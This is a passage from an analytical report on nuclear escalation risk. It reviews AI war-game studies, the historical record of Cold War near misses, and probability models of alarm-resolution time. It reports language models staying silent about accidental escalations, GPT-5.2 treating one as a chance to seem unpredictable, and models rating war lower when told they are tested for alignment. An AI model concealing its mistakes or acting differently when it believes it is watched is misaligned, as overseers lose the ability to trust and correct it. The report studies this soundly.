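The accidents are the part of the tournament closest to a flash war. Whenever a model made a move at the nuclear signaling level or above, the software had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a move one to three steps more violent. The software told that model the change was an accident, but showed its opponent only the new move.

Accidents happened on 46 turns, in 18 of the 21 games. That frequency mostly reflects the odds Payne set, so it is less informative than what the models did after the accidents. With a 10% chance of an accident on each nuclear-level move, a game with 20 such moves has an 88% chance of at least one.

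No model ever used its public statements to tell its opponent that a move had been unintended, although Payne had prompted the models to consider doing so. Some instead looked for an advantage in the confusion. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that the other side might now believe it was willing to escalate unpredictably, and called this a "madman" window.

The opponents interpreted accidents as deliberate moves. Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining what others do by their character rather than their circumstances. That seems a little harsh, since about one nuclear-level move in six was an accident and a player who assumed that a given move was deliberate would usually have been right. Staying silent about an accident is harder to excuse, because the side that did so knew the move was unintended.

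Two accidents produced full strategic war. In one, GPT-5.2 was fighting Gemini for its regime's survival, with a deadline approaching. For most of the game, GPT-5.2's actions had been milder than it announced, and Gemini discounted its warnings. On turn 19, Gemini forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 chose several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets", but the software raised them three steps, to an attack on the capital and population centers. The game ended there, so neither side could explain or respond.

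The LessWrong critic objects that these accidents could only escalate. Real failures can also make a weapon misfire or an order get lost, sometimes leaving a response weaker than intended. This is a fair objection to using the tournament to estimate how often accidents lead to war. It matters less for the finding about silence, because harmful accidents are the ones a state would need to explain.

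Payne doesn't compare how opponents responded to accidental and deliberate moves of the same severity, and no one tested whether admitting an accident would have helped. An opponent might have dismissed the admission as a trick, particularly if it came from Claude, which usually went further than it had announced once a game turned nuclear. A follow-up study could force one side to disclose its accidents and measure whether the fighting slowed.

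If these results carry over to real systems, a state shouldn't count on an AI system to report its mistakes unprompted. The state would have to build in disclosure, for instance by ensuring that any move beyond the system's orders immediately alerts a person who can telephone the other side. Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar notification for drones.

### Crises put as single questions

Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the AI company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Of these, 76 were about escalation in a crisis, and the rest were about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which real country was asking for advice and sometimes added sentences that raised the pressure. This produced 9,514 questions. They asked each model every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

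In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The share of answers recommending either nuclear option ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

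The models were much less consistent than those averages suggest. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of the questions, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Two officials who asked the same question might therefore get conflicting advice, one to make a nuclear threat and the other to hold back.

The models also chose a nuclear option more often when the acting state was North Korea (31% of answers) than when it was the United States (about 10%). Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and models advising China often mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. But a model that predicts nuclear threats from North Korea could mislead an American analyst who uses it to forecast what North Korea will do.

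Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike had a smaller effect. It raised the share of nuclear answers significantly for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

The models had to choose from five fixed answers, which leave out most of what diplomats do. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers, often to propose diplomacy backed by pressure. The fixed answers may have made the models look blunter than they would be in conversation.

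### Why the two studies look so different

Payne reports nuclear use in 95% of games, whereas Jensen and colleagues report that models almost never recommend it. Part of the gap arises because a low rate of nuclear use per decision, which looks negligible in a questionnaire, adds up over a long crisis. If a model has a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons in any one decision, a game with 32 independent decisions has about a 48% chance of including nuclear use.

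The rest of the difference comes from the setting. Payne's models faced opponents who were also escalating, under rules that rewarded the more violent move. Jensen and colleagues' models answered one question about a fixed situation and gained nothing from any answer. Jensen's benchmark is the better guide to a single piece of advice, while Payne's tournament is the better guide to what may happen when one side's advice provokes a reaction from the other. Neither study gives a rate that anyone should apply to real crises.

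How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use varied widely with the setting across three studies. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, had nine models advise a nuclear-armed state whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. The instructions said that the leadership expected to win, and a launch guaranteed victory. GPT-5.2 launched in every English-language run, even when its side was already winning comfortably. But it recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers in the study by Jensen and colleagues, and it rarely went beyond threats in Payne's open-ended games.

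Touchent also found that the language of the question could change a model's answer. When neither side was ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs but only 17% of Japanese ones. In a separate test, with Claude's side already winning, Touchent kept the question in English and told the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese, and it brought up the moral consequences more often in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched most of the time in every language. An adviser's view on killing a country's population should not depend on which language they think in, so a government can't treat a model's answer as a settled judgment.

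### From simulated leaders to real advisers

No state is known to let a language model decide on nuclear use, and the obstacles to that are mostly political. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), Payne writes, "No one's handing nuclear codes to ChatGPT." Panda and Reddie add that a game between models provides data about models, not about the people who would run a real crisis. Payne's tournament therefore can't show whether two human governments would behave the same way, even with more games.

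The models are also out of date. Developers have released several generations since GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, and nobody has published a rerun of the tournament with the strongest models of late 2026. Newer models might be more careful, or just better at winning the games they are given.

The closest evidence on newer models concerns starting a conventional war. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to order a full-scale war. The average rating was 20.7. When Chupilkin added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", every model's rating fell, and the average dropped to 7.3. The models also gave less weight to the chance of winning.

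A model that detects an evaluation may act more peacefully than it would in use, which makes any safety test harder to interpret. Calling the exercise a game may instead make the model act more aggressively. Touchent presented the launch decision as a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Military use would probably not match either condition exactly, so tests should use the system that officers actually have, with its real instructions and documents.

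Language models already help people think about nuclear war. The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank in Washington, used GPT-5.1 to simulate scenarios with different nuclear postures, running each 100 times with varied assumptions. Armed forces already use AI for intelligence analysis and planning. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that refusing such tools would carry its own risk, because analysts would have to rely on smaller samples and narrower evidence.

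RUSI has a point about exploring possibilities. A model can suggest a path to war that planners had missed, and people can then judge whether it is realistic. Counting the results can mislead, however. If 60 of 100 simulated crises end in nuclear use, an analyst may report that a posture is dangerous, when the number mostly reflects one model's tendencies and the wording of one prompt. Another 1,000 runs would make the figure more precise but would not remove the bias. This is a common-cause failure, like the one that put false missiles on several screens at once in 1980, but here the agreement between simulations can be mistaken for 100 independent pieces of evidence.

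Jensen and colleagues recommend some simple safeguards, which are repeating each question, shuffling the options, changing the country and checking whether a better answer is missing from the options. An office preparing options for a leader could do all of this before a crisis, using several models and a group of human experts for comparison, but it might have time for only one query during the crisis.

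## The record of crises driven by human decisions

The language models in Payne's tournament used nuclear weapons in most of their crises. Human leaders have used them in only one war, in 1945, but have threatened or considered nuclear strikes in many disputes since. In most of those disputes no computer misled anyone, so they show how much danger people create on their own, which is the baseline for judging what automation adds.

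### Sixty incidents

Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, listed 60 incidents that led to nuclear war or might have done so. They sorted these by the route a war would have taken. In their scheme, intentional escalation means that a state chose to raise the stakes, for instance by mobilizing nuclear forces or making a nuclear threat. Inadvertent escalation here also includes simple mishaps. Their lists add up to these totals:

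| Route to nuclear war | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Intentional escalation | 29 | Berlin in 1961, Cuba in 1962 |
| False alarm | 15 | NORAD's simulated attack in 1979, the Able Archer exercise in 1983 |
| Accidental, unauthorized or terrorist explosion | 11 | The bomber that dropped two nuclear bombs on North Carolina in 1961 when it lost a wing |
| Inadvertent escalation | 5 | The Soviet submarine B-59 in 1962 |

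Nearly half the incidents were deliberate. In 1961, when the Soviet Union demanded that Western forces leave West Berlin, the US Joint Chiefs concluded that they could not hold the city with conventional weapons. White House and Pentagon officials drew up a plan for a nuclear first strike on 1,077 targets. President Kennedy considered a strike, but instead had an official give a speech revealing how much larger the US arsenal was than the Soviet one. In October 1969 President Nixon, who like Kennedy was not reacting to a false warning, put US nuclear forces on high alert, apparently to make Moscow think he was unstable.

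Equipment failed or misread something in about nine of the 15 false alarms. In 1966 a short circuit made a French display screen show an order for immediate takeoff, and a Mirage IV bomber took off with a live nuclear weapon, although French policy did not allow such flights. This is one of the few cases where a machine produced something like an order and people carried it out.

The counts of 29 entries for people and nine for machines do not measure how much risk each causes, because the entries range from the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki to the Islamic State's attempt to buy "red mercury", a nuclear material that does not exist. Baum and colleagues expect that they found a larger share of American incidents than of those elsewhere, because the United States is more open. Some entries also conflict with better evidence. For example, the list includes US missile crews going on high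 alert in November 1979, which Defense Secretary Brown denied in a secret memo.

Baum and colleagues decline to judge how close any incident came to war. They picture a state's inclination to use nuclear weapons as a line that rises and falls, with war beginning if it crosses a threshold. Nobody can measure the inclination or the threshold, even in hindsight. Experts who study the same incidents reach opposite conclusions. Patricia Lewis and colleagues argued in 2014 that many came quite close to nuclear war, while Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none since 1945 had.

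### Counting near misses

The list includes 33 cases of intentional or inadvertent escalation after the Second World War, none of which led to nuclear war. If each had carried a 10% chance of nuclear war, the chance of getting through all 33 would have been about 3%. With a 1% chance each, it would have been about 72%. The record therefore suggests that 10% is too high as an average, but 33 cases are too few to distinguish 1% from 0.01%, a hundredfold difference in risk.

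Even this assumes that the incidents were separate. Six of the 60 entries come from less than three weeks in October and November 1962: the Cuban crisis itself, the submarine B-59, and four alarms or mistaken orders. Someone who thinks severe crises are the main danger will prefer to count these as one near miss, while someone who worries about small errors will prefer to count six.

The count also depends on which incidents become public. B-59's nuclear torpedo was not widely known about until 2002, and the reported order to launch 32 missiles from Okinawa rests on one veteran's disputed account. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, because few people would have survived a large nuclear war to document it.

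The list of crises is much shorter under a stricter standard. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a study from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, finds only "a handful" since 1945 in which nuclear use was even remotely plausible. The Cuban missile crisis is on everyone's list.

### Six days to think about Cuba

On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba. He was at first inclined to bomb them, and told his advisers that day that the United States would certainly take the missiles out. The Joint Chiefs pressed for a large air strike. But the Soviet government did not know that Kennedy had found the sites, so his advisers could argue in secret for six days. During those days the air force told him it could not guarantee that it would destroy every missile, and he chose a naval blockade instead.

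The Carnegie study quotes the historians James Blight and David Welch on how the two camps reasoned. The hawks favored whatever seemed most likely to get the missiles out, even at a small risk of disaster, while the doves favored whatever made a nuclear catastrophe least likely, even if the missiles might stay. They disagreed about values as much as facts, so better intelligence would not have settled the disagreement.

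Better intelligence would still have helped, because the Americans did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had about 100 short-range nuclear weapons for use against an invasion. If Kennedy had needed to decide on the first day, he might well have ordered a strike, and an invasion could have followed. The crisis is the clearest case on record of extra time changing a leader's choice. However, Kennedy had days to decide because nobody was about to fire the missiles. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a president with 15 minutes to respond to a missile warning would choose better than one with five.

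Taking more time also carried risks. While governments talked, Soviet crews worked on the missile sites, and US bombers stood at the second-highest level of alert. Each extra day was another chance for tired people to make mistakes or for unfamiliar procedures to fail.

### The accidents of 27 October

On 27 October 1962, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Soviet officers on the island had given the order without Moscow's approval. Four days earlier, Kennedy's advisers had agreed to respond to such an attack by bombing the missile site responsible, but Kennedy decided to wait. Software that carried out the agreed reprisal would have hit Soviet troops within hours, when both governments were close to a settlement and did not know it. But human judgment also led to the shootdown, which a launcher that required a code from Moscow would have prevented.

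On the same day another U-2, collecting air samples near the North Pole, strayed over Siberia because the northern lights had interfered with the pilot's navigation by the stars. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters, armed with nuclear air-to-air missiles because of the alert, took off to protect it. The U-2 got away, and nobody fired. Khrushchev later complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could easily have taken the plane for a nuclear bomber. More automation, in the form of modern satellite navigation, would probably have kept the pilot on course.

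Meanwhile, US Navy ships were dropping practice depth charges to make the submarine B-59 surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Washington had described this signal to Moscow, but the description never reached the submarine. The crew had been unable to surface and contact Moscow for two days and did not know whether war had started. According to Baum and colleagues, the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, then ordered the submarine to surface after talking to two other officers.

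The men on the submarine had a nuclear weapon, were under what felt like attack, and had no way to find out what was happening. The popular story that one of the officers, Vasili Arkhipov, saved the world by vetoing the launch is much easier to dispute and may be a legend. The submarine's communications officer recalled that Arkhipov helped calm the captain down, but said that they never came close to firing on purpose and that the real danger was an accident. Sources also conflict on whether the crew could have launched without an order from Moscow.

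The next morning, radar operators in New Jersey mistakenly reported that a missile would hit Florida shortly after nine o'clock. They realized the error only when nothing exploded. They had been running a test tape of a simulated attack when a satellite came into view. The office that should have told them about the satellite had other duties because of the crisis, and the radars that could have checked the report were not operating. At about the time of the predicted explosion, Radio Moscow was broadcasting Khrushchev's agreement to remove the missiles.

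Technically, this alarm resembles NORAD's later trouble with test data, but unlike the peacetime alarms of 1979 and 1980, it came when a crisis had weakened the safeguards.

### Slow messages and a secret bargain

Many of the worst moments of the Cuban missile crisis came from failures of communication. The submarine crew did not know what the depth charges meant. Khrushchev did not control the officers who shot down the U-2. On 26 October he sent Kennedy a private letter offering to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade, and it took almost 12 hours to arrive in full. Moscow broadcast a tougher demand by radio the next morning, before Kennedy had answered, and the Americans wondered whether Khrushchev was still in charge. Faster computers would have done little to prevent these failures, but a direct line between the two governments, which they set up in 1963,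 would have helped more.

On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, privately told the Soviet ambassador what the United States would offer to settle the crisis. It would publicly promise not to invade Cuba, and it would remove its own missiles from Turkey within four or five months if Moscow kept that part secret. The offer made it easier for Khrushchev to retreat, but historians disagree about how much it mattered, because he seems to have been ready to do so before he received the ambassador's report.

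Most of Kennedy's officials did not know he had agreed to remove the missiles from Turkey, and the public did not get a full account until the late 1980s. For a generation, people who studied the crisis learned that firmness had forced the Soviet Union to back down. A machine trained on the public record of that period would have learned the same misleading lesson. The secret part of the bargain also shows the value of a channel through which leaders can make concessions without appearing defeated, which Payne's game did not offer.

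### Able Archer

In November 1983, six weeks after the false satellite alarm that Petrov dismissed, NATO staff practiced the procedures for a nuclear attack in an exercise called Able Archer. Relations between NATO and the Soviet Union were very bad, and Soviet leaders had feared a surprise strike for some time. Baum and colleagues report that Soviet forces put nuclear bombers on runway alert and that Soviet leaders moved to a bunker, but they call the degree of Soviet alarm a matter of "ongoing inquiry".

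In 1984 American intelligence agencies concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a real danger of imminent war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, which reviews US intelligence work, concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow on a "hair trigger" in 1983 without meaning to. The historian Simon Miles, who worked from Eastern bloc archives, argued in 2020 that the 1983 war scare was largely a myth.

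The two sides of the debate over Able Archer are partly arguing about different people. There is fairly good evidence that Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland took unusual precautions, but much weaker evidence that anyone in the Kremlin expected an attack that week. Armed forces can prepare for something their leaders think unlikely, as US bomber crews did when they started their engines in June 1980. Able Archer was probably a dangerous misunderstanding, though much less dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis. New documents could change that assessment.

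Leonard Perroots, the American general who headed intelligence for US air forces in Europe, may have prevented the misunderstanding from growing. He noticed the Soviet activity and advised his commander not to raise the American alert level in response. He did not know how worried the Soviets might be, and the advisory board later called his choice "fortuitous, if ill-informed". A rule that automatically matched an enemy's alert would have started the feedback between frightened states that Schelling described.

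Computers did contribute to the Soviet fear. According to the same board, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ran a model that used about 40,000 weighted pieces of data to compare the two superpowers' strength, and the Soviet score was falling. The KGB also told its officers abroad to look for signs of a coming attack, such as lights on late in government offices. Some reported signs they did not believe in, because Moscow had asked for them. The leaders' fear shaped what officers collected, which then seemed to justify that fear. Modern software could process such reports much faster, but it would still depend on what people chose to send.

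### What experts expect from the next crisis

There have been too few crises to settle how dangerous a new one would be, so the Carnegie Endowment asked experts. In 2024 it held three workshops on possible conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. Thirty-six people took part, including nuclear specialists, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Each workshop considered four invented crises set in 2029, all of which began with 25 deaths.

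Participants estimated the chance that a crisis would rise from each level to the next: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, nuclear use by the United States, and a nuclear attack on a US state. They could also allow for a crisis that skipped levels. Small disagreements about each step multiply into large ones about the final attack. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance puts the chance of that attack at 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% puts it at 1 in 10 billion.

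In the Carnegie study, estimates of the probability of an attack on a US state in one crisis with China ranged from roughly 9% down to about 1 in 10^21, a difference of about 20 orders of magnitude. The study notes that there is probably no real difference between some of the tiniest numbers. But answers that people presumably meant seriously still differed by several orders of magnitude, and nuclear specialists were no more or less pessimistic than forecasters. The results did not show whether crises with China, Russia or North Korea were the most dangerous.

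The experts agreed more about how a crisis would unfold. Their estimates implied that if an adversary put its nuclear forces on alert, there was a 40 to 45% chance that fewer than 100 people would have died by then. In about two-thirds of cases, they thought a nuclear war was more likely to stay limited than to grow. The study recommends paying more attention to preventing early alerts, partly because governments understand alerts better than limited nuclear war.

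The participants' judgments depended mostly on politics. In the workshops on North Korea and Russia, they asked who had died and where, since civilian deaths on allied territory might provoke a stronger response than military losses. In the workshop on China, they paid more attention to how people had died. Some thought one American strike that killed many Chinese people would be more dangerous than a long, low-level exchange that killed as many, and that it would matter whether the first deaths were deliberate. They worried especially about a war over Taiwan that threatened the Chinese government's survival. In every workshop, the participants' judgments depended partly on who was president of the United States.

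Open Nuclear Network (2026), a group that studies ways to reduce nuclear risk, likewise found that the most likely conflict is not the one most likely to turn nuclear. It judged the South China Sea the most probable place for a conventional conflict between the United States and China in the near term, but found that such a conflict would add relatively little nuclear risk because US promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons apply less strongly there. It found that China would add a moderate amount of risk if it gave up its no-first-use promise.

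These estimates differ by factors of thousands or millions, which makes it hard to measure the effect of automation. If automation doubled the chance of nuclear war in a crisis, the change would be very serious but too small to detect in such estimates. Researchers would learn more by asking two groups of experts about the same crisis, described to one group with automated weapons and to the other without, than by asking for the total risk.

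Even shaky estimates like these can affect a real crisis. The Carnegie study cites the journalist Bob Woodward, who reported that in autumn 2022 US intelligence saw a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops at Kherson. This fear, which concerned a leader's possible decision after a defeat rather than a malfunction, apparently led the United States to warn Moscow of the consequences.

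### Machines and human weaknesses

In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (2026), the psychologist Paul Slovic and the security researcher Herbert Lin argue that AI could contribute to a nuclear war just by feeding information to leaders who already have poor judgment about nuclear war. It would not have to launch a weapon, recommend a strike or escape anyone's control. Slovic and Lin think the usual contrast between human and machine danger is misleading.

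They describe psychic numbing, the failure of feelings to keep pace with the number of people who suffer. They also stress that attention narrows under pressure. Saving troops or stopping an attack is easier to picture than ruined harvests and collapsed hospitals on the other side of the world, so decision-makers can focus on the immediate goal and overlook the much larger harm.

The main evidence in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner with no more American troop deaths. Some read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians and others that it would kill 2 million. Support for the strike was 31.6% in the first group and 27.6% in the second, although the death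 toll was 20 times as high.

The participants then saw both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million people fell to 5.1%, but support for using one of the two strikes rose to 40%. The larger strike had made the smaller one look moderate. This is relevant to Kimball's worry about software that offers a president a menu of attacks, because more options could make nuclear use more likely even if the software describes every option accurately.

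Numbing may not explain the whole result. If some people reject any nuclear attack on a city and others accept one to save American troops, the number of deaths would change few answers even if nobody were numb to it. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake. The finding about side-by-side options is more useful because it shows that how an adviser presents a choice can change the decision.

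Slovic and Lin then argue that AI can now deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than anyone can absorb them, and that some will be false or lack context. They imagine a system that detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and a worried official who reads the movement as possible preparation for an attack. A more accurate detector would not help, because the detection was already correct.

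This part of the argument is plausible but untested, since the survey involved no AI. Software could also counter the same weaknesses. A program could show a leader what a strike would do to the people under it, include a ceasefire among the options, or hold back minor reports during a crisis. Whether programs do this depends on what officials ask for, which in wartime may be mostly targets. Slovic and Lin call for institutional safeguards to protect leaders from their own worst impulses, and these would be useful with or without AI.

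### Whether the two risks can be separated

Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported in CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated about a Chinese ship in the Middle East carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. They called off the operation after officials found that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war".

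That is probably too strong. Boarding a ship would have caused a serious dispute with China, but several more decisions would have had to go wrong before anyone considered nuclear weapons. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) makes the better point that the chatbot was under direct human supervision throughout. A person asked it for help and passed on what it produced, commanders acted on the report, and other people caught the error.

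People can make the same mistake without a chatbot. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. Chatbots may make such errors more frequent, because they let one analyst produce more reports that look well researched.

It is hard to divide the blame between crises and false alarms into percentages, because each makes the other more dangerous. Suppose a severe crisis has a 1% chance of ending in nuclear war, a convincing false alarm during the crisis raises this to 3%, and the same alarm in calm times carries almost no risk. When a false alarm occurs during a crisis, preventing the alarm would have removed two-thirds of the danger, and preventing the crisis would have removed nearly all of it. The two shares add up to far more than 100%.

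Some cases are still easy to attribute to either people or machines. Kennedy's officials drew up their first-strike plan in 1961 without prompting from a machine, and a short circuit started the French bomber's takeoff in 1966. Others, such as the false warning over Florida, the KGB's computer model and the Chinese ship, are mixed. The 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan was mixed in another way, since leaders ordered each step but drones may have made the steps easier to order.

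It is more practical to ask what would have happened if one thing had been different. In the case of the Chinese ship, investigators could find out whether the commanders knew that a chatbot had identified the cargo, whether anyone had checked its answer against another source, and how long it took to do the check that stopped the operation. If the commanders did not know about the chatbot, a label on the report saying it was the source might have prompted that check before US forces began to prepare.

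## Probability models and the effect of decision time

The Carnegie experts' estimates are too scattered to show the effect of automation, but a probability model may do better, at least for comparisons. The modeler breaks the route to war into steps, such as a crisis, a false alarm and a decision to launch, then puts a number on each step and combines them to estimate the risk of war. The estimate can be no more reliable than those numbers, but the modeler can change one of them, such as the time a leader has to decide, and see how much the estimate changes.

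### A false alarm in a long crisis

In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) modelled the minutes between a strategic alarm and a launch order. Later models draw on this early work. They concluded that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning. They also saw evidence that both superpowers expected to have to adopt it in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's figures, they calculated that under launch on warning, a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack about 50% of the time.

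The chance of war is lower than the chance of a dangerous alarm. To estimate it, we also need to know how often long crises occur, which Barrett and colleagues note that the 1986 model left out, and how often a leader would launch on such an alarm. Suppose there is one long crisis every 50 years, with a 50% chance of a dangerous alarm in each. The chance of war would be 1% per year if leaders always launched on such an alarm, and 0.05% if they launched one time in 20.

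The assumption of launch on warning matters at least as much. Sennott and Crissey had made it in an earlier simulation. They counted every missile display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm and assumed that war would follow whenever one lasted beyond the launch deadline. In 1985, Marsh objected that this left out NORAD's actual procedure, in which people judge the data at every step and do not automatically treat an unexplained alarm as an attack.

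Her objection is convincing for peacetime but weaker for a crisis, because under the rules Blair described, NORAD might have treated an unexplained signal as evidence of an attack. The 50% figure is best read as a warning about what would happen if both sides followed their most dangerous procedures, since it gives little indication of whether they would.

### A fault tree for inadvertent war

In 2013, Barrett and colleagues added the missing steps using a fault tree, a diagram that engineers also use for nuclear power plants. It starts with the disaster and works backward through the events that could lead to it. The modeler multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough.

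The top event in this tree is a launch by either the United States or Russia in response to a false warning. In calm times, a false alarm must reach the level of a threat assessment conference, officers must then raise it to a missile attack conference, and a leader must decide to launch. In a crisis, a lower-level alarm can also lead to a launch, because it can become just as serious if nobody resolves it before time runs out.

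The tree also includes a terrorist nuclear explosion that one country mistakes for an attack by the other, but this matters little. In the main version of the model, ordinary false alarms produce serious false warnings at a median rate of 0.01 a year, compared with 0.0006 for terrorism.

Barrett and colleagues gave most of the inputs a range rather than a single value.

| Input | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
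| Chance of a crisis between the United States and Russia | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Missile display conferences on possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | US figures for 1977 to 1983 |
| Threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | US figures for 1977 to 1983 |
| Chance that a leader launches on the most serious false alarm, in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all equally likely | No known case |
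| The same chance, in calm times | 0 to 100%, weighted toward low values | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |

A computer then drew values from these ranges 10,000 times and calculated the annual probability of war for each draw. Barrett and colleagues ran one version in which leaders might launch at any time and another in which they would launch only in a crisis.

| Version | Median | Mean | 90% interval |
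|---|---|---|---|
| Launch possible in calm times | 0.9% a year | 2% a year | 0.02% to 7% |
| Launch possible only in a crisis | 0.3% a year | 1% a year | 0.001% to 5% |

These risks are large if the estimates are even roughly correct. Over 50 years, a risk of 0.9% a year gives a 36% chance of war, and 0.3% a year gives 14%. But the intervals are very wide, and the upper bound of the second is 5,000 times its lower bound.

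Crises account for about half of the average risk in the first version. But with the average values for how often a crisis occurs and how long it lasts, the two countries are in crisis for only just over half a day per year.

The absence of a nuclear war so far hardly narrows the range of risk estimates. Barrett and colleagues calculated that the 37 years without one from 1975 to 2012 were enough to reject an average annual risk above 8%. Extending the same test to 2026 lowers that limit to about 6%. If the annual risk were 0.9%, there would have been a 63% chance of avoiding nuclear war for those 51 years, so its absence is little evidence against the 0.9% estimate.

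### A launch decision nobody has observed

The chance that a leader would launch is the input with the least evidence behind it. Barrett and colleagues knew of no crisis in which a leader had faced a false alarm at the highest level, so they used a uniform prior, which treats every probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The average of this prior is 50%, which amounts to assuming that a leader who receives such an alarm in a crisis is as likely to launch as not.

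Each case in which a leader decides against launching lowers the average probability of a launch. After *n* such cases and no launches, the average is 1/(*n* + 2). For calm times, Barrett and colleagues counted one case, the Norwegian rocket, which gives an average of about 33%. Ten such cases and no launches would still give an average of about 8%.

Oddly, this means the model gives a higher risk of launch when a near miss turns out to have been less serious. For example, Podvig doubts that Yeltsin faced a launch decision in 1995. If he is right, the case should be dropped, which raises the average chance of a launch in calm times from one in three to one in two.

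Assuming that a leader in a crisis would launch on only one false alarm in 100 would reduce the launch probabilities by a factor of 50 and lower the crisis-only median from 0.3% a year to about 0.006%, or one in 17,000. There is no good evidence for choosing between these figures. Officers dismissed the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 before they reached the president, so those incidents do not show what a president would have done.

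The model also depends on Russia behaving much like the United States. Barrett and colleagues assumed that both countries require warnings from two kinds of sensor in calm times but accept a warning from one in a crisis. This contradicts Podvig's account, in which Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before launching. In the model, both countries have the same rate of alarms but Russia has less time to resolve them, so Russian launches probably make up more than half of the crisis risk. If Podvig is right and Russia still follows the Soviet procedure, most of the crisis risk from Russian launches should be removed from the estimate.

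Other inputs are old. NORAD stopped releasing its alarm counts in the mid-1980s, and Barrett and colleagues had no Russian counts. They recognized that some of their ranges were probably too pessimistic, while the model left out many other ways the system could fail. They sensibly advised readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values, which suggests using the model mainly to compare situations.

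### When time runs out

The part of the model most relevant to automation is a short formula for the race between checking an alarm and the deadline for launching. The chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is:

exp(−*w*/*y*)

Here *w* is the decision time and *y* is the average time that officers need to resolve an alarm. If the two are equal, 37% of alarms are still unresolved at the deadline. The share falls to 14% if *w* is twice *y* and to 0.7% if *w* is five times *y*.

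For example, NORAD held 149 display conferences on possible threats in 1980. At that rate, a 20-day crisis would produce about 8.2 alarms. If leaders have ten minutes to decide and officers need an average of two to resolve an alarm, each alarm has a 0.7% chance of remaining unresolved. The expected number of unresolved alarms is then 0.055, and the chance of at least one is 1 − exp(−0.055), or about 5%. Cutting the decision time to five minutes raises that chance to about 49%.

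The table shows this example, then repeats the calculation with values from Barrett and colleagues' appendix. The last four rows use their best guesses for launch on warning, and each row covers the case where every alarm seems to show the same kind of missile.

| Case | Decision time (*w*) | Average time to resolve (*y*) | Chance that one alarm stays unresolved | Chance of at least one in a 20-day crisis |
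|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.7% | 5% |
| Half the decision time | 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 8% | 49% |
| Half the decision time, checks twice as fast | 5 minutes | 1 minute | 0.7% | 5% |
| United States, land-based missile | 20.25 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 0.3% | 2% |
| Russia, land-based missile | 16 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 1% | 8% |
| United States, submarine missile | 3.25 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 40% | 96% |
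| Russia, submarine missile | 0 minutes | 3.5 minutes | 100% | Over 99% |

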